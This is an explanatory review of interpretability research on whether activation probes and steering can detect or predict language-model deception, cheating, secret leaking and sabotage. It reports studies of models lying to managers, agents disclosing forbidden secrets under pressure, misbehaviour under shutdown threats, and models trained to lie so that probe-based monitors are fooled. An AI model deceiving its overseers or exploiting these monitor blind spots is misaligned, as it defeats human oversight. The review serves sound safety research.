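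In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested probes on models that had a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. They trained one probe on factual statements that followed an instruction to be either honest or dishonest, and another on short role-play scenes in which a character had an incentive to lie or to tell the truth. In one test scenario, the model acts as a trading bot, receives an insider tip that company policy forbids it to use, and may trade on it anyway. Its manager then asks whether it had inside information. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports that the AUROCs on a model with 70 billion parameters were between 0.96 and 0.999.

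Probes trained on such simple material worked in more elaborate scenarios, which is impressive. However, the trading bot has a name and a detailed persona, so Smith and colleagues are unsure whether the model was deceiving anyone or following what it took as a cue to role-play. The probes also read the tokens of the response itself, so they could detect a lie while the model was telling it, but that is a different task from predicting one.

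### Retests on other kinds of lie

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a separate set of lies and tested them on four parts of *Liars' Bench*, using the model Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The table gives AUROCs for a standard linear probe at two depths in the network. The last column is for a probe trained and tested on different halves of the same part of the benchmark. That probe read the activations after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

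| What the model lies about | Probe at 20% depth | Probe at 66% depth | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its identity, when told to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender, which it must keep secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

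An AUROC of 0.13 is much worse than guessing and means the probe usually ranked an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie. The last column shows that the activations did contain information that separated the two, but the probe's direction was reversed for these lies. Moustafa and colleagues note that the original benchmark's results showed the same reversal in Llama 3.3 70B.

A probe may have learned to detect something that usually accompanies honesty rather than honesty itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues tested eight earlier probes for this problem, including Apollo's and one from Anthropic's sleeper-agent work. They had three models answer the same factual questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona that rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what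 the ordinary assistant would say. That definition is debatable, because a model playing a flat-earther may not be trying to mislead anyone, though a user could still come away with a false belief.

On Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 when each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. But every false answer in that setup followed a persona prompt. When the researchers prefilled both the true and false answers after the same persona prompt, Apollo's instruction-based probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and its role-play probe fell from 0.94 to 0.82.

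Another of their tests compared a true answer that broke the instructions with a false one that followed them. The model was told to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. One prefilled answer was "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and the other was "[11]", which is wrong but in the right ones. One of Apollo's smaller probes scored well here, but it ranked answers backwards in other tests. All the other earlier probes usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs from 0.03 to 0.39. They had apparently learned to respond to whether the model was following instructions. That might also help explain the reversed scores in the table, since a model that denies hazardous knowledge is doing much what its safety training taught it to do.

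Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe partly on examples in which the prompt demanded a wrong answer, so that telling the truth meant disobeying the prompt. This probe scored 0.98 when both answers followed the same persona prompt, though the researchers expect other confounders remain. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on tests that separated what was true from what the user expected to hear. Haralambiev found that probes tuned to inner conflict can miss a model whose reasoning endorses its harmful act.

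Even a probe with a high AUROC may catch few cases once researchers limit its false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsification by agents under pressure. The probe caught 57% of the deceptive runs when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 19% when it flagged 1%. Gemini produced the runs, but the probe used activations from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The probe therefore couldn't use any information in Gemini's activations that was missing from the transcripts.

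*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a more favourable result for agents that commit sabotage. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the misconduct had begun than either a language model monitoring the agent or the agent's own reports did. On Qwen3.5-397B, the probe led the monitor by 25 to 28 percentage points. This is good evidence that activations can help detect misconduct, but it does not show that the probes could have given advance warning, because the steps came after the misconduct had begun.

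### Detecting a behaviour and predicting it

In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a behaviour was at each point in a model's reasoning. They studied four open reasoning models and six behaviours. Three of the behaviours were choices in multiple-choice questions, where one option showed a preference for immediate reward, for wealth or for the model's own survival. In the other three, the model wrote freely and had to decide whether to help with a harmful request, whether to obey an instruction slipped into the material it was working on, or whether to side with a person whom readers of an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong.

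The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt. Depending on the model and the behaviour, between 23% and 88% of the prompts produced the behaviour in some responses but not in others. The researchers then cut each response after every sentence, restarted the model ten times from each cut (thirty times for one of the models), and labelled the cut with the fraction of restarts in which the behaviour followed. For example, a cut was labelled 0.7 if the model went on to help with a harmful request in seven of ten restarts. Very small differences in wording could change this fraction. In one example, the model complied 70% of the time when the response began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to".

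They trained a linear probe on 100 prompts to predict these fractions from the activations at the end of each sentence, then tested it on another 100 prompts from the same dataset. Depending on the model and behaviour, the probe correctly predicted the more likely outcome in 64% to 91% of cases, with accuracy above 70% for 20 of the 24 combinations. Its estimates of the fraction were typically off by 0.2 to 0.3 on the multiple-choice questions and by 0.1 to 0.2 on the other tasks. That was clearly better than random guessing or always predicting the dataset's average.

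Part of the error comes from the labels. If the true chance of a behaviour is 50%, the fraction from ten restarts will miss it by about 0.12 on average, so even a perfect forecaster would appear to make errors of that size. Accuracy figures can overstate a forecaster's skill when one outcome is much more common. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option in less than 8% of its ordinary answers, so a forecaster who always predicted that it wouldn't would be right for the large majority of prompts.

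Kortukov and colleagues also trained an identical probe on activations from the final answers only, where the behaviour was already present in the text. This probe was much worse than the first at forecasting the outcome from earlier points in the reasoning. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and nearly disappeared in the final answer.

This happens because detecting a behaviour and predicting it require different information. Once a model has written "I can't help with that", a probe can succeed by recognising a refusal. Halfway through its reasoning, the model may have written only a neutral summary of the request, so the probe has to use whatever in the activations makes a refusal more or less likely. A direction that represents "this text is a refusal" may not be present yet, even if the model is almost certain to refuse.

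Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent future behaviour separately from behaviour that has already occurred. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but the probe trained only on final answers may have failed on reasoning text simply because the activations there are different. The researchers also did not test how well a classifier could predict the outcome from the words alone, so the successful probe may have relied on content that any reader could see, such as a sentence about the dangers of the request.

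Luikham's experiments on Llama show a similar gap. A probe that read the answer detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.98, but one that read the last token of the prompt scored only 0.60. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' experiments, however, tool calls were already highly predictable at that stage. How early a choice becomes predictable therefore seems to vary considerably between behaviours and models.

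Kortukov and colleagues then used their forecasts to control the models' behaviour. At each step, the model wrote ten candidate sentences, and the researchers kept the one with the highest or lowest forecast from a probe. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally sided with the person in the wrong in 70% of its verdicts. Selection reduced this to 14% or raised it to 94%, although 8% to 15% of the responses no longer contained a readable verdict. Some effects were small, such as a fall from 7.7% to 6.3% when the researchers selected against wealth-seeking in gpt-oss-20b. These results confirm that the forecasts can distinguish sentences that lead towards a behaviour from sentences that lead away from it. But the method changes only the text, not the activations, so it can't show that the pattern itself influences the model.

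### Eighteen indicators of misaligned thinking

A detector might generalise better if it looked for several smaller signs instead of one broad property such as deception. *Probing the Misaligned Thinking Process of Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, divides misaligned thinking into 18 indicators and uses linear probes to detect them. The researchers trained the probes on automatically generated conversations and tested them on a different kind of data, a mix of established benchmarks, misbehaviour elicited with automated tools, and ordinary harmless conversations.

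Across five misaligned behaviours, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.935 on the unfamiliar benchmarks and raised few false alarms on the harmless conversations. They transferred much better than most of the lie detectors in the retests above, although five behaviours cover only part of what could go wrong. A strong language model that judged the conversations did about as well, so for these behaviours the activations may contain little that a careful reader of the text would miss, though probes take less computing power to run. The AUROC measures how well the probes recognise misaligned behaviour, but it doesn't measure how much warning they would give before a harmful action.

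### The tests that a predictive claim must pass

The failures above suggest five requirements for anyone who claims that a pattern predicts an action:

- Test the pattern on scenarios that were absent from the training data.
- Compare cases within one type of scenario, so that recognising the scenario earns no credit.
- Train a classifier on the text of the same cases, and report how much the activations add.
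- Compare the result with always guessing the more common outcome.
- Record the activations before the model acts, and check that it has not already announced what it will do.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tests whether a linear probe can predict when an AI agent will leak a secret. The agent has to write a status report in a simulated workplace. It has access to a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator has told it never to share. A second agent openly asks for the secret for up to 20 rounds, and the first agent often refuses several times before giving in. Before each call, meaning a message or tool use, the probe estimates whether that call will reveal the secret. The secrets are random strings, so a text search can label every leak without any judgement about intent.

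Raghav trained the probe on five scenarios, tested it on a sixth, and repeated this until each scenario had been the test. Leaks tended to come in early rounds, so a rule that rated early rounds as risky would have looked successful. To prevent this, Raghav compared each leaking call only with harmless calls from the same scenario and round. Any score that depends only on the scenario and round then gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

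The probe read the last token of the input, before the agent produced any output. On Qwen3-32B, it identified the leaking call with an AUROC of 0.96 in unseen scenarios and 0.98 on new episodes from scenarios it had been trained on. Leaving out calls in which the agent had already promised to share the secret made little difference. gpt-oss-20b was harder to predict. On new episodes, the probe scored 0.82 at the last token of the input, and a version that read the agent's private reasoning scored 0.91.

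The warning came very late. One call before the leak, the score for Qwen3-32B in unseen scenarios was 0.75. It was 0.67 when Raghav asked whether the agent would leak the secret in the current round or the next, and 0.53, hardly better than guessing, when he asked whether it would ever leak the secret. Any claim that activations predict leaks therefore has to include the time span, because the same activations and leaks can support "this agent is about to give in" while giving almost no support to "this agent will give in eventually".

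Only 38 of the 1,825 calls in the new Qwen3-32B episodes were leaks, so always predicting "no leak" would have been 98% accurate without catching any. Raghav therefore set the probe's threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes where nobody asked for the secret. At that threshold, the probe caught 31 of the 38 leaks and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the agent never gave in. About a quarter of the flagged calls were real leaks, and that share would fall if leaks were rarer.

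The probe did only slightly better than a simple text classifier trained on the same labelled calls. On the new episodes, the classifier, which counted words, scored 0.96 and the probe scored 0.98, a difference within the margin of error. In unseen scenarios the probe's lead was small but reliable, at about 0.035. A commercial language model that read the same conversations, without any training on leaks, scored 0.75 on the new episodes. Most of the probe's advantage over that model therefore came from training on labelled examples. Raghav cites two other 2026 studies of agents in which monitors that used only text often matched those that used internal states.

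Raghav also checked whether the probe responded to the breach of the rule or just to the disclosure. In new episodes, some agents had permission to share the secret. When an agent shared it immediately after reading the file containing it, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not they were allowed. At other times it flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. But nobody had pressed the agents that had permission, so the difference might reflect the pressure rather than the rule. Raghav leaves open whether the probe detects a decision to disclose the secret or only the situation that prompts one.

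## Why a pattern that predicts may cause nothing

The doubt about what Raghav's probe detects applies to any pattern that predicts misbehaviour. Removing the pattern might prevent the misbehaviour or make no difference.

### A shutdown threat in half the runs

In this invented example, researchers run an agent 1,000 times. In 500 of the runs, the prompt threatens to shut the agent down. The agent misbehaves in 200 of those runs and in 10 of the other 500. The researchers find an activation pattern that fires when, and only when, the prompt contains the threat.

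The pattern looks like a fairly good predictor. It fires in 200 of the 210 runs with misbehaviour (95%) and in 300 of the 790 runs without it (38%). If each run with misbehaviour is paired with each run without it, the pattern fires only in the run with misbehaviour in 59% of pairs, and in both runs or neither in 39%. Counting each of these ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.79.

Among the 500 runs with a threat, however, the pattern always fires, so it can't separate the 200 bad runs from the 300 good ones, and its AUROC is 0.5. The researchers could have made the same predictions by reading the prompt.

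If no later part of the network uses the pattern, deleting it would leave all 210 cases of misbehaviour, because the threat affects the agent by some other route. If the pattern is instead the only route by which the threat affects the agent, deleting it would be like removing the threat, and only about 20 cases would remain, based on the 2% rate in runs without threats. Every score above, including the 0.5, is the same in both situations, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

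A pattern can track an action without producing it in at least five ways:

- Something in the prompt produces both the pattern and the action.
- The activations contain the information, but no later component uses it.
- The model settles on the action elsewhere in the network, and the pattern is a by-product.
- The probe has learned the labels of its training examples, so its score reflects the probe more than the model.
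- Researchers searched thousands of candidates and picked one that matched the behaviour by luck.

Comparing runs with the same prompt helps show whether the prompt causes both the pattern and the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the pattern is a by-product of the model's choice of action. Suppose a second pattern fires in exactly the 210 bad runs because it follows the selection of a bad action and shapes the wording of the agent's final report. Its AUROC is 1, even among the runs with a threat. It could also appear well before the action, since a model may select an action many tokens before carrying it out. Deleting the pattern would change the report but not the action. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls patterns epiphenomenal if researchers can read them but they have no causal connection to the output. It recommends combining readout with steering for this reason.

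### A probe that detected the layout of the prompt

The shared cause can be as trivial as the prompt's formatting. Several studies trained probes to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user requests and took the probes' success as evidence of *evaluation awareness*, meaning that a model represents that it is being tested. But many benchmark questions also differ from ordinary requests in format, because they follow a rigid template such as multiple choice.

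Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark-style questions. The probe classified 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the test items written as casual conversation. Rewriting the requests in an academic tone without the benchmark format had almost no effect, so the probe was evidently responding to layout. If a model behaved better on multiple-choice questions, this probe would predict good behaviour whether or not the model represented that it was being tested.

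Devbunova also trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, so that format no longer predicted purpose. This probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests and recognised all the conversational test items. However, its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts, so it may have learned partly to recognise the collections.

### Control tasks and their critics

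Researchers studying grammar debated what probes show before researchers studying deception did. By 2019, a probe could read a word's part of speech from a language model's activations with about 97% accuracy. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) asked whether this showed that the activations represented grammar or only that the probe had learned the task. With enough examples, a flexible enough probe can learn any labelling of words, as long as the activations still identify each word.

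Hewitt and Liang's *control task* randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags. "Dog", for example, might get tag 17 in every sentence. Because the tags are random, training gives a language model no incentive to represent them, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

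Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before transformers were widely used. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, a gap (called selectivity) of 26 percentage points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its main advantage was in memorising the random tags. Cutting it to 10 hidden units lowered its score on random tags to 80.6%, with almost no loss on the real ones. Dropout, the most popular method of restraining probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

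Selectivity could also change which layer looked best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on parts of speech than its second, but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points, compared with 26.0). Word identity may have been easier to read in the first layer.

A probe for misbehaviour can memorise too. If its examples come from 50 programming tasks, it may learn which tasks usually lead to cheating. The equivalent control would give each task a random label and apply it to every run of that task. A probe that did about as well on these labels as on the real ones could be getting its score by recognising the tasks.

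Later researchers disputed how Hewitt and Liang built their controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in a control task. The best possible model for the control therefore only memorises each word's tag, which makes the control a poor match for the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probing method scored 74% on random tags, although other tests had suggested it was unusually bad at learning a task by itself. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. A word's random tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine the tag.

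Despite these objections, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probe accuracy. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adapts the idea to difference-of-means directions, which are much less able to memorise because researchers compute them on one dataset and apply them unchanged to another. It compares each direction's score with scores from randomised labels and from randomised directions, allowing for the spread of each set of random scores. A probe that passes such checks detects something present in the activations, but the model may not use it.

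### Luck among thousands of candidates

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain where activity appeared to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the analysis tested very many places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar result with BERT, an early transformer. All its trained weights were replaced with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its activations still correlated, at the usual 5% significance level, with whether the review was positive.

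Sparse autoencoders produce so many features that many can appear to predict a behaviour by chance. If researchers test 16,384 features against a behaviour unrelated to any of them, they should expect about 819 to pass at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a feature would need a p-value below about three in a million to pass.

But correcting for the number of tests isn't always enough. A probe trained on the random BERT also predicted sentiment better than chance, probably because random weights still pass on information about which words are in the sentence. So the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 randomised versions, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. The paper calls this a low bar, since it shows only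 that training made a difference. Checks that need less computation include shuffling the labels and randomising only part of the network.

### Removing information to see whether the model needs it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses information that a probe can read. They trained a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed from the activations the directions the probe used, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final word-prediction step and measured how much its accuracy fell.

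To test whether the damage was specific to the removed property, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. In another test, they gave the property back as an extra input and retrained the last step. If accuracy recovered, the loss of that property was enough to explain the damage.

BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%, because the words it had to predict were visible in the input.

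| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removing it | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the start and end of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would have scored about 59%, yet removing this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. Removing broad parts of speech lowered it by 32 percentage points. Across six properties, how well a probe could read a property was not significantly related to how much removing it affected BERT's accuracy. Six properties is a small sample, but the phrase results alone show that a probe can read information that BERT's final step doesn't use.

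Despite these results, BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because the researchers removed them just before the final step, and earlier layers may already have used them. When BERT had to predict hidden words, the task it was trained on, removing the boundaries lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A large drop can also be hard to interpret. To remove information about grammatical dependencies, the researchers had to take out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but taking out 738 random directions also reduced it to 12%.

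Later experiments used the same approach to study properties closer to misbehaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that activations in 14 models contained a shared signal of whether an answer was correct. Removing the signal changed 1.5% of predictions, but only five of 800 problems were suitable for that test. On a wider set of 224 problems, removing it changed 5.5% of predictions, so the signal seems to have had a small effect.

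In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 when prompts told the model to answer incorrectly. Removing the probe's direction changed 18% of the model's true-or-false answers, so the direction affected some answers, but most didn't depend on it.

Tiwari and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder to see which parts of the direction mattered. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed about 7% of answers. Removing 16 features that the probe weighted heavily *and* that the model's answer was sensitive to changed 12%, and removing 16 random features changed less than 1%. The first set changed fewer answers than the second but shifted the probe's reading more than three times as much, so choosing features by their effect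 on the probe would have favoured the set with less effect on the answers.

Removing the more effective features didn't make the model honest either. Of 90 answers that changed, 86 went from "true" to "false", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from a single layer of one model, but they show that a model may use only part of a probe's direction, because a probe can combine features that affect the model's answer with others that mostly affect the probe's output.

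### Knowing where a fact is does not show where to edit it

Even an experiment that changes activations can mislead researchers who use it to answer a different question. *Causal tracing* is a form of activation patching used to locate facts in a model. Asked which city the Space Needle is in, a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 92%. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.1%. Researchers then copy activations from a few neighbouring layers of the original run into the noisy run. If the probability recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

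Developers of fact-editing methods used tracing to choose which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this choice on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. They traced each fact, then replaced it with a false one by editing the MLP weights of one layer at a time. If tracing showed where to edit, the edits should have worked best in the layers with the strongest tracing results.

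The tracing results did not predict editing success. The correlation between the two was −0.13 in layer 6, the default for the main editing method, and close to zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The high success rate of the main editing method can't account for the whole result. That method succeeded more than 96% of the time on average in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and reinforcing it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, while the choice of layer explained 58.5% on average.

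Hase and colleagues suggest this is because many layers could store a given fact, and an edit in one can override what others have added to the residual stream. They still consider tracing informative about where the information travels, but an editor needs to know where a change will have the most effect. They also warn that a successful edit may add no evidence about where the model stored the fact.

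The same mistake is possible with misbehaviour. Even if a shutdown threat is easiest to trace in layer 20, another layer may be a better place to intervene. An edit to layer 20 could also stop misbehaviour that began elsewhere. Hase and colleagues studied short factual prompts in two fairly small models, so their numbers may not carry over to agents. But in any model, where a behaviour arises and where an edit would best change it are separate questions.

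### What a comparison across models adds

A pattern found in one model may be an accident of that model's training. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam et al., 2026) looked for a more general relationship in over 20 OLMo, Llama and Mistral models. It compared how toxic each model's output was with how strongly its activations encoded the toxicity of the prompt and of the text that followed. The models encoded both kinds of toxicity strongly, particularly in their lower layers. Models that encoded the prompt's toxicity more strongly tended to write less toxic text.

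The trend across models suggests that deleting a toxicity pattern could backfire, since a model may need to recognise toxicity to avoid it. A developer might want to delete the pattern because, within a single model, it probably predicts toxic output, as toxic prompts tend to lead to toxic replies.

But models differ in many ways at once, including size, training data and safety training. Safety training might make a model both better at recognising toxic prompts and less likely to continue them, without the recognition affecting the output. Models from one family also share much of their design and training, so 20 models provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would. Even a reliable trend across models can't show what would happen if someone strengthened the encoding in one of them.

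Waldis and colleagues report causal evidence as well as a correlation, so the link is less likely to be purely accidental. They also found that both behaviour and activations varied between kinds of toxicity, such as threats, so the overall trend may not hold for each kind.

### When a non-causal pattern is still a useful warning

A barometer forecasts storms without causing them, and a pattern in a model's activations can likewise help predict misbehaviour without causing it. In the invented example, reviewers who read only the 500 runs in which the pattern fired would find 200 of the 210 cases of misbehaviour with half the work.

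In *AgentDecept*, for example, probes read one model's activations to detect falsification by another. Those activations can't have caused what the other model had already done, yet they helped to detect it. The paper recommends using such probes alongside other evidence when auditing agents. The probes were less sensitive to a wider range of deception that included concealment and evasive answers, catching 36% of those cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns.

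Such a warning sign works only while the pattern and the behaviour keep occurring together. If every prompt in a new setting contains a shutdown threat, the pattern is always active, so reviewers can't use it to tell when the agent will misbehave. The pattern also stays inactive if the agent starts to misbehave because of a tight deadline instead. A causal pattern can also miss misbehaviour that has a different cause, but a non-causal pattern can stop predicting the behaviour even if the model still produces it in the same way.

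The relationship between a pattern and what it predicts can even reverse. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), models play a game in which they should tell an ally a secret value, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies can't distinguish the true value from the answer the model is supposed to give, because the two are always the same. If the probe learns to detect the answer, it will get the true value backwards in conversations with rivals, where the two are always opposite.

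In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained by reinforcement learning to lie to every rival, the probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. A monitor that checked the model's answers against this probe would tend to find agreement and miss the lies. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals scored 1.000. It had twice as many training examples, and it may only have been reading a copy of the secret value, which the prompt stated. But its success shows that the true value could still be read from the model's activations.

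Ordinary validation might not reveal the danger. In another of Jayabahu's experiments, two probes on the same Llama model were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. When rivals replaced the allies in those conversations, one probe scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

Training a model can make a pattern less useful as a warning sign even if nobody trains against the pattern. Jayabahu cites a study of four models in which the average score of probes on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 after reinforcement learning that did not use the probes. Training against the pattern carries a more obvious risk. If developers in the invented example trained the agent until the pattern stopped firing, they might lose the warning while all 210 cases of misbehaviour remained.

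*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) tested this kind of training on models with about a billion parameters. Training against a probe made toxicity somewhat harder for probes to detect, but training against a classifier that judged the text made it harder still. New probes trained afterwards regained high accuracy, so the activations still contained information about toxicity. The experiments couldn't establish whether the training had removed the toxic processing or had only stopped it from affecting the output.

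## Testing for cause by changing the activations

Researchers test whether a pattern helps to produce an action by changing the pattern while the model runs and checking whether the action changes. They can do this by steering, ablation or activation patching, each of which tests something different. All three can mislead, because an intervention may change a model's behaviour, or leave it unchanged, for reasons unrelated to the concept under study.

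### What each intervention tests

Let x be an activation and d a direction of length 1. The product x·d measures how far x extends along d. If y is the activation at the same place in another run, the three interventions are:

steering: x′ = x + αd

ablation: x′ = x − (x·d)d

patching along d: x′ = x + (y·d − x·d)d

Suppose x = (5, 10) and d = (0.6, 0.8), so x·d = 11. Steering with α = 5 gives (8, 14), which raises the value along d to 16. Ablation gives (−1.6, 1.2), which lowers it to 0. If the other run has a value of 2 along d, patching gives (−0.4, 2.8), which also has a value of 2. Researchers can also patch a whole component by replacing x with y.

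The two runs in a patching experiment should differ only in the property of interest, such as whether the prompt contains a shutdown threat. Otherwise the patch may carry over other differences. An advantage of patching over ablation is that it uses a value the model actually produced, while ablation uses zero, which may be unusual. If honest runs average 6 along d and cheating runs average 11, zero is unlike either kind of run, so researchers sometimes use the average instead of zero.

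Steering tests sufficiency, meaning whether adding d is enough to make an agent cheat on tasks that it would otherwise have done honestly. Ablation tests necessity, meaning whether the cheating stops when d is removed. Patching can test either, depending on whether researchers copy activations from a cheating run into an honest one or the reverse. Because models choose their words at random, the results are usually changes in how often a behaviour occurs.

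Ablating a pattern and adding it can each mislead when used as the only test. Suppose an agent cheats when it registers either a threat or a tight deadline, and a prompt contains both. Ablating the threat pattern doesn't stop the cheating, because the deadline is enough to cause it, but adding the threat pattern to a run with neither would cause cheating. Suppose another pattern stores the location of the test file. Ablating it stops the cheating because the agent can't find the file, but adding it to an honest run has no effect. Researchers who used only ablation would wrongly conclude that the file-location pattern triggers the cheating and that the threat pattern has no effect.

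What a causal test can show also depends on the outcome it measures. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied directions that separate correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. Steering along such a direction changed Qwen2-7B's rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points, and the experiments included random directions as controls. The paper also concluded that the directions were necessary, because erasing them from the activations left probes unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But this shows only that the probes needed the directions. To show that the model needed them, researchers would have to check whether its answers changed after the erasure.

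### Pushing activations outside their normal range

A model's later layers learn to work with the activations that earlier layers normally produce. A large enough change can move activations outside their normal range and impair the model generally, so the behaviour under study may disappear along with many others.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.3-70B to insult the people a user mentioned, then steered it away from toxicity. Adding the same vector to every token raised its non-toxicity score from 20 to 85 out of 100. At the same strength, the steered model won only 6% of comparisons with the unsteered model on ordinary requests, where 50% would mean no loss. The researchers took the two measurements at slightly different layers, so they aren't perfectly comparable, but the model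 may have been less toxic partly because it could barely follow instructions. A separate score for fluency and coherence stayed at 90, close to normal, so checking that the text reads well isn't enough to detect this kind of damage.

Herbster and colleagues reduced this damage by steering only tokens whose value along d was below a threshold m, the probe's boundary between good and bad behaviour. One of their methods moves each such token to a fixed target value. The other reflects it across the threshold:

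x′ = x + 2α(m − x·d)d, if x·d < m

With α = 1 and m = 4, a token at 1 moves to 7, while a token at 3.9 moves only to 4.1. In the toxicity test, both methods raised the non-toxicity score to about 80 while keeping the win rate near 50%.

The target method did worse when Herbster and colleagues used it to make the same model more honest. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 82% to 66%, but only to 79% with the mirror method. They explain that many tokens in ordinary text fell below the honesty threshold, so the target method moved them unnecessarily. The target was also extreme, at 36 standard deviations above the average for honest responses. This figure overstates how unusual the target was for a single token, because single tokens vary more than averages over whole responses, but the push was still very large.

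### Comparing the effect with unrelated directions

A moderate push can also change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with its direction. In an invented experiment, an agent cheats in 20% of its runs. Adding a direction labelled "desperation" raises this to 45%, which looks like a strong effect. But unrelated directions of the same size raise it to 38% on average. Disturbing the agent at all therefore accounts for 18 of the 25 points, and only 7 belong to the concept. (This assumes that the two effects simply add up.)

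Even the 7-point difference between 45% and 38% may be noise. With 200 runs per condition, its 95% confidence interval is about −3 to 17 points. Detecting a true difference of that size 80% of the time would take about 770 runs per condition.

The average also doesn't show how much the effects of the unrelated directions vary. If the researchers tried 20 of them and four raised cheating above 45%, the desperation direction would be unremarkable. The choice of controls matters too. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with anything that later layers respond to, so it may have little effect. A direction for another real concept, such as cooking, is usually a harder test. For ablation, the control must remove something that is normally active, because removing an inactive feature changes nothing.

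### Steering against dishonesty and cheating

Herbster and colleagues' work on honesty provides some of the better evidence that one direction can affect behaviour in many settings. The researchers found the direction using 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security hole during a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The honest and dishonest prompts differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers then applied the direction in quite different tests of Llama-3.3-70B.

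| Test | No steering | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers on the MASK benchmark | 54% | 81% | 76% |
| Games won by the crew when the impostors are steered | 49% | 95% | 80% |
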